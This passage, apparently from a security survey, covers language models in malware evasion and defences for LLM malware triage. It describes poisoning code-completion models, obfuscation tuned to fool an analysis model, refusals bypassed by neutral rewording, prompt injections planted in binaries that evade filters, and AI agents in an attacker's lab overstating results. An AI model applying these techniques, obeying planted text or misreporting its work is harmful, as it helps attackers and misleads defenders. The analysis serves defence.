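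CODEBREAKER, an attack that Yan, Wang and colleagues published in 2024, targets code-completion models, which suggest the next lines while a programmer types. The attacker posts files with a security flaw in public code repositories, where model developers may collect them as training data. A model trained on these files then suggests the flaw in situations the attacker has chosen. Malware has to do something harmful when it runs, but insecure code can behave perfectly until somebody exploits it, so watching a program run is little help against this attack.

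Earlier attacks that poisoned a code-completion model's training data could hide the flaw in the training files, but the model's suggestions still contained it in plain form, where a static-analysis tool could catch it. In CODEBREAKER, GPT-4 rewrites the insecure code so that checkers miss the flaw but it remains. The code-completion model learns and repeats the disguised version, so the flaw is hidden both in the training data and in the programmer's editor. The researchers tested the attack against static-analysis tools and language models acting as reviewers.

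The attack works only if the attacker's files reach the training data and survive cleaning, and the researchers poisoned models much less capable than today's coding agents. But the attacker has to disguise the flaw only once, and many programmers could then receive it without seeing the attacker's files.

### Disguises aimed at a model, and pages that change on every visit

The controlled studies of 2024 used models that are now well out of date. *The Cost of Understanding*, from Elastic Security Labs, describes how engineers at the security company Elastic spent a week in April 2026 investigating how cheaply a model could invent obfuscation that would defeat another model. The other model was Claude Opus 4.6, working as an analyst with a professional decompiler.

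The engineers first used Tigress, a powerful academic obfuscator, to disguise a small puzzle program. Claude could defeat some levels of obfuscation, but heavy obfuscation greatly increased the time and computing cost. The engineers then had AI write new techniques, test them on Claude and improve them. They found that effective techniques were cheap and quick to develop, and that these exploited Claude's limited context window, the limited budget for each analysis and its tendency to take shortcuts.

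Elastic's test covers only static analysis, and a puzzle program is simpler than most malware. The test still matters for triage, because an attacker only has to make a program take more time or money to analyze than the defender will spend on one file among thousands, even if the program can still be understood.

After its earlier study, Unit 42 demonstrated an attack in which the disguise happens in the victim's browser. The victim opens a page that contains no malicious code. The page sends text descriptions of the required code to a commercial model, and the browser assembles and runs the scripts the model returns. The researchers rebuilt a real phishing page this way. Each visit produced different code with the same function, and the code arrived from a trusted company's address.

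The model refused an openly malicious request but answered when the researchers described the same function in neutral terms. It also made errors, though more specific descriptions produced working code in most cases. Unit 42 says attackers could use this method but has not caught them doing so. Of the malicious pages that the company detects each day, 36% already assemble code in the browser, and using a model makes that code more varied. A detector that examines the finished page can still identify a false login form that sends passwords to a stranger.

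### Malware that calls a model

Several malware families have put a model to work, but only some of them use it as a disguise.

| Malware | What the model supplies | Reported status |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | New versions of the malware's own code | Experimental |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Commands that collect files and system details | Used against Ukraine |
| HONESTCUE | Code that fetches and runs more malware | Probably a proof of concept |
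| CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM | Decoy code, written before the attack | Used against Ukrainian organisations |
| CLOSEDQUORUM | A choice of the next action | Found with dummy access keys |

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes PROMPTFLUX, a script that installs other software, which Google identified in early June 2025. It has a module for requesting new code from Gemini to avoid antivirus programs. One version was meant to have Gemini rewrite the entire script every hour, and to include the same rewriting instructions in each new copy.

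The author had disabled the function that would have replaced PROMPTFLUX's old code with the new. Other features were incomplete, and the version Google found could not compromise a device. PROMPTFLUX is therefore good evidence that somebody wanted self-rewriting malware, but it doesn't show that such malware works. Each hourly copy would have come from the previous one, so a single serious mistake by the model could have prevented any further copies.

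In 2025, APT28, a group backed by the Russian government, used malware called PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine, where authorities call it LAMEHUG. Google says this was the first time it saw malware query a language model in a live operation. The malware was disguised as an image generator. In the background, it queried an open-weight Qwen model on the hosting service Hugging Face for Windows commands, ran them without checking them and sent the results to the attackers.

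The model supplied commands to PROMPTSTEAL but did not rewrite its code. This kept the commands out of the file, where a static scanner might have recognised them, but the file contained the requests for them instead. The commands also did things typical of information-stealing malware, such as copying documents, which behavioural detection can pick up.

The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* added HONESTCUE, malware that gets source code from Gemini, compiles it in memory and uses the resulting program to download and start further malware. The generated code never reaches the disk, where a file scanner would look. Its requests to Gemini contain nothing plainly malicious, so a model is unlikely to refuse them. Google suspects that a single developer or a small group with limited skill is behind it, and reported no technique that had fundamentally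 changed the threat.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) for May describes more practical uses. Intruders linked to Russia used two programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, against Ukrainian organisations. Both contain large amounts of harmless code that plays no part in the attack. LONGSTREAM checks the computer's daylight-saving setting 32 times, apparently to look like a routine administrative script.

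CANFAIL also shows a weakness of disguises written by models. Its source code still contained comments, apparently from the model, that marked certain blocks as unused, so an analyst or a triage model could tell which parts to ignore. The attackers could have deleted the comments but evidently didn't check the code carefully.

### The cost of depending on an outside model

Malware that calls a commercial model needs an internet connection, a valid access key and a provider that keeps answering its requests. If the key is in the file, an analyst who finds the file can report the key. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind the PROMPTFLUX malware and used what it learned to train Gemini to refuse such requests. The provider may also see every request, which gives it a record of the attack that it would not have if the malware did not call its model.

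The connection also leaves traces in the file that tools such as Talos's CAIRN look for. A rewrite can change the rest of the program, but the program still needs a way to reach the model.

Google calls the price of advanced models and computing power one of the main barriers for attackers, as quoted in Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). Many attackers steal access instead. PROMPTSTEAL probably used stolen keys, and in 2026 Google found a criminal server that managed more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for AI services. Another program, QUIETVAULT, used AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for passwords.

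Attackers have also tried to avoid depending on one API key or one company. PROMPTSPY, malware for Android phones, uses Gemini to work out where to tap on the screen, and its operators can send it a new key when the old one stops working. But they send the key through an ordinary control server, which defenders can find and block.

CLOSEDQUORUM has models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini vote on its next step from a fixed menu, instead of taking commands from a server. Help Net Security reports that Talos confirmed this design by static analysis but never saw CLOSEDQUORUM run against a target.

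A program that carries its own model avoids the provider. Mohseni and colleagues dismissed this approach for malware in 2024 because the file would be enormous and easy to notice. University of Toronto researchers have since built a prototype worm that carries its own model, according to iTnews' *Researchers build self-replicating AI worm with BYO LLM*. The worm runs a small open-weight model on infected machines with suitable graphics processors, and weaker machines send their queries to those machines. In 15 week-long tests on an isolated network of 33 machines, it spread to an average of 20.4 machines.

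No provider could have cut that worm off. But the researchers had filled the network with common weaknesses, and a defender could notice the activity from moving a large model between machines and running it there. The test measured how the worm broke in and spread, not how well it disguised its code.

Attackers can avoid all these drawbacks by using the model before the attack, on their own computers. They can then test and repair the code and send out a finished program that never contacts a model. This probably explains why attackers used decoy code in real operations while PROMPTFLUX remained an experiment.

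### A cheaper form of an old practice

In November 2025, Google described malware that uses a model to change its behaviour as the start of a new phase. There is a reasonable case for this view. A signature is useful because it catches many copies of the same file, so it loses most of its value if each victim receives a different one. Metamorphic malware posed the same problem long before language models, but attackers needed the skill to build a rewriting engine, whereas now they can ask a model to rewrite the code.

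In the cases so far, language models have mostly increased the quantity of malware rather than its quality. Computer Weekly's *APT36 unleashes AI-generated ‘vibeware’ to flood targets* reports on a campaign that the security company Bitdefender links, with medium confidence, to the Pakistani group APT36. The group used models to rewrite malware in several programming languages, some of them rare, and produced new variants almost daily. Security products have been exposed to fewer programs in rare languages, so their existing detection methods work less well on malware translated into them.

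Many of these programs were faulty. One password stealer could never send its developers anything because they had left a placeholder in place of their server's address. The group partly made up for poor quality by infecting some victims with several programs at once. If each program independently had a 30% chance of evading detection, at least one of three would do so 66% of the time. The real benefit is probably smaller, because programs that do the same things tend to trigger the same behavioural alarms.

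IBM's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* describes a program, likely written by a language model, that criminals used in a ransomware attack in early 2026. The program kept their access to a server open for more than a week. IBM calls it "relatively unspectacular" and considers the time saved in development more important than the code itself.

In 2026, the security company Sophos discovered a more serious attempt at evasion by an attacker with links to ransomware. The attacker had built a laboratory to test malware against endpoint detection and response (EDR) products, which monitor behaviour on company computers as well as examining files. Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026) reports that AI agents read published security research, prepared experiments and recorded the results, with one Claude Opus 4.5 agent coordinating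 the others.

The attacker produced nearly 80 modules covering more than 70 techniques, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Uses AI to Build EDR Evasion Tools*. The AI agents reported that almost all of the modules worked after repeated improvement, but Sophos found that the recorded test results did not clearly support this. People still reviewed each stage, and the finished malware contained no AI. Sophos concluded that the case hardly changes defenders' priorities. The company discovered the attacker's laboratory because files from a test folder set off alerts.

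This case is the best reason not to treat behavioural detection as a complete defence. A model can help an attacker look for actions that a particular product fails to notice, which is different from making code look unfamiliar. In *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*, McBroom (2026) is more confident that existing behavioural detection stops code written by AI. However, she works for Unit 42, whose parent company sells such detection, and the Sophos laboratory shows that attackers are also using AI to try to evade it.

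Analysts may also miss some of the models' influence. In Help Net Security's *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (2026), Lindsay Kaye of HUMAN Security lists tidy comments, uniform log messages and emojis as signs that a model wrote the code. Compilation removes the comments, and obfuscation hides much of the rest. She still sees attackers using conventional obfuscation toolkits, but finds it hard to tell whether a person or a model devised a custom technique. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent careless attackers.

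For now, the evidence points more to language models making code easier to disguise than to a new form of evasion. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, takes a similar view of AI-assisted attacks in general. He told reporters in November 2026 that most attackers still exploit known weaknesses, but much faster and on a larger scale, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. Making code easier to disguise can still do a lot of damage to a defence that relies on the same file appearing more than once.

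## Which defences work for a model that reads hostile code?

No published defence reliably keeps planted text from influencing a model. The most dependable defences use ordinary software to limit the damage when planted text succeeds. In a 2026 experiment, a fixed rule outside the model blocked every unsafe action that planted text had led two models to propose. However, such a rule is better at preventing unsafe actions than wrong verdicts. A security team also has to decide how much evidence a model needs before it can clear a file, and what happens to the file when the model gives no answer.

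### Warnings and marked data

The simplest defence is a warning in the prompt that an attacker may have written parts of the file. One such warning, from Choi and colleagues, roughly halved the number of malicious programs that Gemini labelled benign, but nothing forces a model to follow it.

Santos-Grueiro tested several defences with RARE-Bench, a benchmark published in July 2026. He compiled each of a set of harmless C programs in several versions, including a clean one, one with misleading text or names, and one with similar additions that were not misleading. These three versions behaved the same on a fixed set of inputs, so comparing them shows how a model reacts to a program's appearance.

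In the largest test, four models answered questions about 30 programs, in 11,520 calls. With no protection, the misleading content raised the rate of false conclusions by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 9.6). With a protective prompt, it didn't raise the rate (−4.3 to 5.0). The intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be chance. The prompt did no measurable harm to ordinary work, as the models completed 92.2% of tasks on clean programs with it and 91.9% without it.

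A stronger measure is to mark the file's contents as data and keep them apart from the analyst's instructions. David C, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, reports that Microsoft found several ways of marking data that make injection harder, and that even simple tags can help.

Santos-Grueiro measured the effect by testing GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on the same 20 new programs, for a total of 40 cases. Text planted in each program suggested a tool action that the analyst had not requested. When the file's contents were mixed in with the rest of the prompt, the models proposed the action in 35 cases. They never proposed it for the clean versions. When the prompt presented the contents only as data, they proposed it in 15 cases.

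That is a large improvement for a simple change, but 15 of 40 is still far too many for an agent with access to dangerous tools. Attackers can also imitate the marks, as in macOS.Gaslight.

### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can also train a model to prioritize its user's instructions over anything in a document that looks like an instruction. In training, the model receives documents that contain stray commands and scores higher when it continues with the original task. The security team gets this protection without building anything, but can check it only by testing the model.

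The Gray Swan scores discussed earlier suggest that developers have had very uneven success, since the rate of compromise within 15 attacks ranged from 2.3% to 94.3%. This kind of training also does little against false claims, such as the cover stories that Gemini 2.5 Pro believed.

A team should therefore prefer a model that scores well on prompt injection tests, but design the rest of the system as if the model will sometimes follow injected instructions.

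### Filters that look for planted text

A filter checks the file's text before the analysis model receives it. Crawford and McClure (2026), in *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested two filters for an agent that reverse-engineers programs with the decompiler Ghidra. They put text that imitated the agent's own messages into 20 harmless programs, to make the agent describe a different program from the one it was analysing. This worked every time on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model.

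The first filter searched for the usual format of chat markers. A minor format change got all 20 programs past it. The change also weakened the attack, but 8 of the 20 altered programs still fooled Qwen3-8B and 10 fooled a larger model. David C sees the same weakness in any list of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can reword a message in endless ways.

The second filter was a classifier trained on examples of clean and planted text. It could examine either a list of the program's readable strings or each function's decompiled code.

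| What the classifier examined | Original attacks caught | Adapted attacks that passed the filter and fooled the agent |
|---|---|---|
| String listing | 20 of 20 programs | 20 of 20 programs |
| Decompiled functions | 15 of 24 functions | 13 of 20 programs |

There are 24 functions because four programs had planted text in two places. The perfect score on string listings disappeared completely once the attack was adapted to the filter. Crawford and McClure also showed that an attacker can store text so that it appears in the decompiled code but not in the string listing. A filter therefore has to examine everything the model receives, including the decompiled code, where this classifier missed more than a third of the original attacks.

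The adapted attacks came from an automated search that had access to the classifier's probability score after every change. An attacker facing a company's private filter would have much less information. The classifier was also trained on only 40 malicious programs, so a better-trained one might resist attacks for longer. Even so, a filter that fails this badly against an informed attacker shouldn't be the only defence.

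The classifier's other drawback is false alarms. On a separate test set, it had a precision of 0.833, a recall of 1.0 and an accuracy of 97.6%. These figures are consistent with a set of just 41 texts, in which it caught all five malicious texts and wrongly flagged one of the 36 harmless ones. If that rate of 2.8% held in practice, the classifier would raise about 280 false alarms for every 10,000 harmless texts. However, a rate based on one mistake is very uncertain, and the harmless texts came from beginners' programs, which look little like commercial software.

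A filter is still worth having, because many attackers are careless. Several of them copied FRUITSHELL's comment word for word, and a simple search would find every copy. Planted text is also evidence that a program is malicious, since legitimate programs rarely contain messages to malware scanners. A cover story is harder to filter because it can read like an ordinary product description.

### Rules enforced outside the model

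David C recommends putting more effort into deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary software that always gives the same answer to the same request. He compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into misusing its legitimate powers. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable", so the designer has to limit their powers instead.

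One principle, from an online discussion involving Willison, is that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A model that reads malware should therefore have no access to passwords, internal systems or the control that releases files from quarantine, because nobody would give those to the malware's author.

RARE-Guard, the set of defences that Santos-Grueiro tested on RARE-Bench, applies similar reasoning to individual actions. The model can't run a tool itself. It has to submit a request that names the tool, the settings, the purpose and the pieces of evidence behind it. Separate software then checks four things:

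1. The tool is on an approved list.
2. The settings have the permitted form.
3. The analyst has granted permission for this action.
4. The action stays within limits on resources.

The software rejects requests for unrestricted system commands and for programs or network addresses that the attacker chose. It doesn't need to check whether the planted text is persuasive.

This rule denied all 15 unsafe actions that the models still proposed after their prompts marked the file's contents as data. In a matching test where the request came from the analyst instead of the file, the rule allowed it in all 40 cases, which shows that it did not simply block every action.

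Permission to act did not guarantee a useful analysis, and only 8 of the 40 legitimate requests led to one that met the study's standard for success. The experiment did not test the same requests without the rule, so it can't show how many of the failures the defence caused. A later test with real tools suggests that the models were the cause. The software carried out all 32 legitimate requests, but the models completed the whole task, including a correct final report, in only 6 of those sessions. They did so in 31 of 32 sessions on clean programs without such a request.

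The later test added no evidence about how well the rule blocks harmful actions, because the models ignored the planted text in all 32 attack sessions and so attempted nothing that the rule would deny. The case for the rule rests mostly on its design, since planted text can't change what it permits. An attacker can still look for a harmful action that it already permits. The rule also covers only tool use, so it can't stop a model from wrongly writing "benign" in a report.

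### How one string becomes three witnesses

When an attacker plants a string that names some capability, several tools can report that capability and seem to corroborate one another, even though their reports all come from the same string. A model that receives these reports may not check whether they share a source.

RARE-Guard makes the model cite the evidence for each claim by a reference number. Outside the model, a table records which place in the program each piece of evidence came from, and the model can't edit this table. If *R* is the set of records that the model cites and that are relevant to the claim, a simple check counts the records:

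support = |R|

The provenance check counts the separate origins instead:

support = |{origin(r) : r ∈ R}|

With three reports of one string, the simple check counts three and the provenance check counts one. If a claim needs two pieces of support, the first check accepts it and the second sends it back as unproven. (Both checks also look at the kind of evidence. A piece of text can prove that a word is in the file, but not that the program does what the word describes.)

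Santos-Grueiro ran both checks on the same 40 draft reports, each about a program with a planted false claim. The simple check accepted the claim in 23 drafts and the provenance check in none. Both accepted all 40 true claims in a separate set of drafts. When he altered the table so that every record appeared to have its own origin, the two checks agreed in every case, which confirms that their results had differed because of the information about origins.

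He then used three real analysis tools, Ghidra, r2pipe and angr, on 16 further programs, again with two models. No false claim passed the simple check when the model received the output of a single tool, but all 32 false claims passed when it received all three outputs. The provenance check stopped all 32 and kept all 32 true claims.

Using one tool would avoid the false agreement, but it could leave true claims unconfirmed, depending on the tool. The system confirmed all 16 true claims in the test with Ghidra alone, but only 9 with r2pipe and 5 with angr. Keeping several tools and tracking their sources is therefore the better choice.

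In half of the 16 programs, the misleading records came from different places in the file but derived from one earlier record. A check that looked only for identical locations accepted all 16 false claims about these programs. The check worked only when it also followed the recorded links between sources. An attacker who planted several unrelated strings would leave no such links, and the system would then depend on its rule that text alone doesn't prove a capability.

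An outside check can also fail because it examines the wrong part of the answer. In all 32 attack cases with the combined tools, the model's free-text answer repeated the false claim that the provenance check had rejected. Santos-Grueiro fixed this by having software write the final report from only the approved claims. Similarly, an older checker in the first experiment changed none of the 28 false conclusions that reached it, in most cases because it was checking something else.

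These results are promising, but the tests were narrow. The programs were synthetic and harmless, the tests of the individual rules covered only two models, and the planted content was not adapted to the defence. The system still accepted the false claim in 6 of 32 drafts about programs with no planted content. Provenance checks remove false agreement between sources but do not correct a model's other mistakes.

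The experiments did not include a cover story like the one in ALIBI. The same approach could help if the system treated "this is a genuine product" as a claim that needs outside support, such as a valid digital signature. Without that support, the model could mention the product's name in its report but couldn't use it as a reason to clear the file.

### When the model gives no answer

The malware authors who tried to provoke refusals were counting on a scanner that passes a file when the model gives no verdict. Security Arsenal (2026) recommends that defenders treat a refusal as a detection signal. It offers no measurements, but the basic reasoning is sound, because a file the model has not assessed shouldn't pass as safe.

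The size of the benefit depends on the traffic. In an invented example, a company scans 10,100 files a day, of which 100 are malicious. Twenty of the malicious files contain text that always makes the model refuse. The model also fails to answer for 1% of the harmless files. When it answers, it catches 90% of the malicious files and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones.

```text
10,100 files (100 malicious)
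  |
  +-- "malicious":   270 files (72 malicious)  -> analyst
  |
  +-- "benign":    9,710 files ( 8 malicious)  -> released
  |
  +-- no answer:     120 files (20 malicious)  -> released or analyst?
```

If the company releases the unanswered files, 28 malicious files get through. If it sends them to an analyst who judges them all correctly, only 8 get through. This adds 120 reviews a day, or 20 hours of work at ten minutes each. One in six of those reviews finds malware, a higher rate than in most alert queues.

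The gap would widen if attackers noticed the weakness and put the text in all 100 malicious files. The first system would release all of them, while the second would release none and give its analysts 398 reviews instead of 390. Planting the text would hurt attackers facing the second system, because without it the model would have missed ten of their files.

An attacker could flood the second system with harmless files that provoke refusals. At ten minutes each, 2,000 such files would take analysts 333 hours to review. It therefore makes sense to hold each unanswered file and run automatic checks first, such as an older scanner, a different model and a test run in isolation, so that analysts review only the files these checks don't resolve.

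Developers' safeguards also block some honest security work, so a refusal doesn't prove that the code is malicious. The reason for the refusal helps in judging how suspicious the code is. A warning about nuclear weapons on an accounting script is far more suspicious than a general warning about hacking on a known security tool.

The scanner should treat a timeout, a garbled reply or an incomplete reply like a refusal. It is safest to accept only a complete verdict in a fixed format and to hold everything else.

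### Checking what the model received

A model can give a clear verdict on a file it has only partly read, as happened with the largest scripts in Cloudflare's experiment. ESET notes that a model might also receive only part of an awkwardly structured file.

The software that prepares the prompt can attach a record of how much it left out to the verdict. Suppose a script is 4 megabytes long and the model received 1 megabyte. A verdict of "malicious" may still be sound, because one harmful passage is enough, but a verdict of "benign" applies to only a quarter of the script and shouldn't clear the rest. The scanner can divide the script into pieces, but the pieces need some overlap, and a model that reads them separately may miss an attack spread across several. Removing copies of well-known software libraries would also leave less for the model to read.

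A security system should deobfuscate code before the model judges it, so that the model sees something closer to the real program. Preferably, conventional software should do the exact calculations, as in Google's system for JavaScript. The original file should stay available, because the deobfuscated version can contain mistakes or preserve an attacker's misleading names.

The system can run the sample in a sandbox, a closed environment where software monitors what a program does, such as which files it changes and which servers it contacts. An attacker can't fake this evidence simply by adding a comment to the code. A program that copies the browser's saved passwords is suspicious even if its description calls it a photo editor. Some malware stays inactive when it detects a sandbox, though, so an uneventful run is weak evidence that a file is safe.

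An agent needs to treat the sandbox's log as carefully as the file. Santos-Grueiro gives the example of a trustworthy tool that records a network message. The record is good evidence that the program sent the message, but the attacker wrote its text. An agent that trusts the whole log can still follow an instruction in that text.

### Letting no single model clear a file

A second model can catch malicious programs that the first one misses. In Choi and colleagues' main experiment, Gemini alone would have cleared 30 of the 35 malicious Windows programs. Requiring GPT-5.5 Pro to classify a program as benign too would have blocked all 35.

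Requiring two models to agree that a file is harmless raises the number of false alarms. If each model wrongly flags 2% of harmless files and their mistakes are independent, at least one of them will flag 3.96%, or about 396 harmless files in 10,000 instead of 200. If the models tend to make the same mistakes, the second will add fewer false alarms but also catch less of what the first missed.

Adding models that pass work to one another can make an attack more likely to succeed. Santos-Grueiro cites an experiment by Chang and colleagues in which planted text got GPT-4o to run an attacker's code 2% to 4% of the time when it worked as a single agent and 72% to 80% of the time in a system of several cooperating agents. Each agent in that system saw only part of the context and relied on what another had reported. A second model is more useful as a check when it examines the original evidence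 without seeing the first model's conclusion.

The other opinions don't have to come from language models. An ESET product brochure describes a cloud sandbox that unpacks a program, analyses it statically, observes it running, and compares the results before giving a verdict. The company says this avoids giving one AI system "unchecked authority". The brochure is marketing and doesn't show how well the product resists planted text, but the methods fail in different ways, which is the main reason to combine them.

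### Official guidance

Government guidance from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports limiting what a model can do. David C wrote in December 2025 that a system that can't tolerate the risk left after other measures may not be a good use for a language model. He also advises buyers to be wary of any product that promises to "stop" prompt injection. OWASP's 2025 entry on prompt injection also recommends minimal privileges and human approval for high-risk actions.

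In October 2026, NIST issued ten principles for managing the identities and permissions of AI agents. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they separate what an agent is allowed to do from what it decides to try, and call for access that is minimal, temporary and easy to withdraw. NIST says that "guardrails alone are insufficient". The principles closely fit RARE-Guard's rule for tools, but they cover agents in general and don't explain how to judge a malicious file.

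NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (preliminary draft, December 2025) describes AI as a way for defenders to sort large numbers of alerts, but warns that it can give confident wrong answers and that attackers can manipulate it. Organisations therefore need to keep checking whether the technology is mature enough for their purposes. NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the draft and was still revising it in April 2026, according to its *Discussion Essay* (2026).

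Other work at NIST concerns AI systems after deployment. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which it says supports continually monitoring and updating AI systems. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports on a workshop in May with more than 400 participants. Participants warned that ordinary monitoring of networks, computers and accounts may not detect a prompt injection. They also pointed out that an incident can be hard to reproduce, because an AI system may respond differently the next time.

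Good records help with both problems. David C suggests logging the model's full input, output and tool use, and paying particular attention to failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts to get an injection right. In a triage system, the log should include the exact text the model received, so investigators can later tell whether the malicious lines were in the prompt.

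On 9 November, NIST (2026) published a draft catalogue of attacks on AI agents and the corresponding defences, and it is accepting comments until 18 December. According to Biometric Update, NIST also acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten of its principles for agents.

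## How far can the published studies be trusted?

Most published studies are good evidence that a weakness exists, but much weaker evidence of how often an attack would succeed against a current product. Researchers usually tested a few models on a small set of files or requests, and they defined success in different ways. Many of the models have since changed or disappeared.

### From lists of threats to measurements

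*When LLMs Meet Cybersecurity* (Zhang, Bu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 300 works on language models in security from 2023 onwards, covering 25 models. GPT-3.5 appeared in 86 works, GPT-4 in 56 and Claude in two, so the early findings are largely about two OpenAI models. The reviewers complained that many studies relied on case studies without a full method. Trying a few prompts and describing the replies can reveal a weakness but not how common it is.

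The benchmarks in that review include large tests of security knowledge, such as one with 10,000 questions. A model can do well on such a test and still be misled by a false description inside a malicious file. The review treats jailbreaks mainly as a challenge for future work.

In their broad survey of threats, Li and Fung sort research from 2022 to 2025 into four classes: prompt injection and jailbreaking, other attacks on a model's inputs or training data, criminal misuse, and agents that pursue goals of their own. None of these classes covers code disguised so that a model misreads it. Li and Fung also repeat a 90% success rate for one automated jailbreak method without saying how many attempts it needed or who judged the replies, so the figure cannot be compared with others.

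Later reviews selected their sources more systematically. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, screened 2,003 papers and kept 198. Beljulji and Gür chose only 17, mostly on finding flaws, generating test inputs and writing exploits. Judging by their summaries, none of the 17 tested code disguised to fool a model. Beljulji and Gür concluded that the papers used models, data and techniques too different for their results to be compared directly.

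*Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) notes that few recent studies cover these centres, where analysts monitor an organisation's networks and sort its alerts. Yet many companies would use a triage model there. Most measurements of planted text in malware date only from 2026.

### Nine pitfalls in 72 papers

*Chasing Shadows*, which Evertz, Risse and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, is the most thorough check of the field's methods. They searched eight leading conferences in security and software engineering for papers from 2023 and 2024 in which a language model was essential to the work, and kept 72 of more than 1,000 candidates.

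Fifteen researchers checked papers for nine pitfalls. Each paper had two reviewers, who assessed it independently and then discussed their differences. A larger group settled 25 of the 648 ratings.

| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Papers where it was fully present | Papers including partial and likely cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model ambiguity | The paper doesn't identify the exact model version | 53 | 62 |
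| Data leakage | The model may have trained on the test data | 15 | 47 |
| Surrogate fallacy | Researchers apply results from one model to others without testing them | 14 | 34 |
| Context truncation | The input doesn't fit in the model's context window | 14 | 24 |
| Prompt sensitivity | Researchers use one fixed or vague prompt for every model | 13 | 23 |
| Model collapse | A model trains on text that other models wrote | 10 | At least 10 |
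| Label inaccuracy | A model labels the data and nobody checks the labels | 8 | 15 |
| Spurious correlations | The model relies on clues unrelated to the task | 4 | 22 |
| Data poisoning | A model trains on unchecked data from the internet | 3 | 20 |

All 72 papers had passed peer review, yet each had at least one pitfall. The papers discussed only 15.7% of these pitfalls, and none mentioned model ambiguity.

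A paper with a pitfall can still reach a correct conclusion, and some pitfalls are hard to avoid. For example, outsiders can't inspect the training data of most commercial models. The ratings involved judgement, and the reviewers' average agreement was 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The study also has inconsistencies, such as giving the share of papers affected by data leakage as 65.2% in one place and 57% in another.

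Evertz and colleagues ran four case studies to find out how much the pitfalls matter. In the one on context truncation, they found that between 41.7% and 64.9% of the flawed functions in three popular datasets were longer than 512 tokens. Yet eight of the 15 papers on finding flaws used at least one model that could accept no more than that. Such a model may miss a flaw because the faulty line was cut off. Current models can accept far more, but Cloudflare still had to shorten 47 of its 100 malicious scripts to fit them into the models it tested.

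In another case study, on model collapse, the researchers repeatedly retrained a small coding model on its own output, and the code it wrote became more erratic over ten generations. This matters for studies that train a model on generated code, but most attacks on triage models don't involve training. The case studies on model versions and leaked test data have wider consequences.

### Models that change or disappear

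A name such as "GPT-4" can refer to several versions that behave differently. Evertz and colleagues gave models a secret key, told them to protect it and made 1,000 attempts to extract it from each version. One version of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the key in 4.63% of attempts and another in 16.11%. A paper that named only "GPT-3.5 Turbo" could have reported either rate.

Copies of an open-weight model can vary too, because people often compress them to save memory. A heavily compressed copy of CodeLlama revealed the key in 69.52% of attempts, and a lightly compressed one in 14.29%. Two copies with the same level of compression but from different suppliers revealed it in 15.49% and 58.16% of attempts.

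Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, tried to repeat published experiments. They started with 85 papers from two software engineering conferences in 2024. Eighteen used OpenAI's models and seemed to supply everything needed to repeat the work, but the researchers could run only five. Two of the five partly matched the published results, and none matched fully.

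One of the five papers reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9% of programs from Python. The repeat runs suggested a rate between about 46% and 55%. The original paper didn't name the exact version of GPT-4, so the two teams may have tested different versions.

One study tested whether GPT-3.5 could find security flaws. Over 30 runs with the same prompt and settings, the share of its warnings that were correct (its precision) varied from 50% to 82%. A team that ran the test only once could have reported either figure.

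Missing material was a more common obstacle than withdrawn models, which affected five of the 18 papers. Of the original 85 papers, 35 supplied no code or data and another 15 supplied too little to use. Eight of the 16 papers with an official badge for reusable material no longer met its requirements. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025), an analysis of 640 papers, also found that badges don't guarantee that others can repeat the work.

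Researchers who test open-weight models can keep copies, so the models they tested won't disappear. But the results may not apply to the commercial model that a security team uses, and assuming that they do is called the surrogate fallacy.

### When another model decides what counts as success

Jailbreak studies often produce thousands of replies, too many for people to read, so researchers usually have another model judge which ones are harmful. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four automated judges with human labels on the same 596 replies. The success rates below are calculated from the precision and recall that Gao reports.

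| Judge | Apparent attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Human majority | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier, trained for this task | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3% |

The replies never changed, so the whole difference comes from the judge. Gao also put a sentence of refusal in front of harmful replies and left the rest alone, which made the three general models reverse between 39% and 88% of their correct verdicts. All three are small, and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so larger judges may do much better.

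In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues collected human labels for 6,642 replies that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. By their counts, people considered only 1,437 (about 22%) harmful. (The paper's text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies.) On a balanced selection of these replies, four other judges did little better than chance.

That test was unusually hard, because it left out the plain refusals that any judge would recognise. It shows that judges are unreliable on doubtful replies, not that they are wrong about half of all replies. Doubtful replies matter most when an attack makes many attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies. If a model gives 500 harmless replies to the same request, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%.

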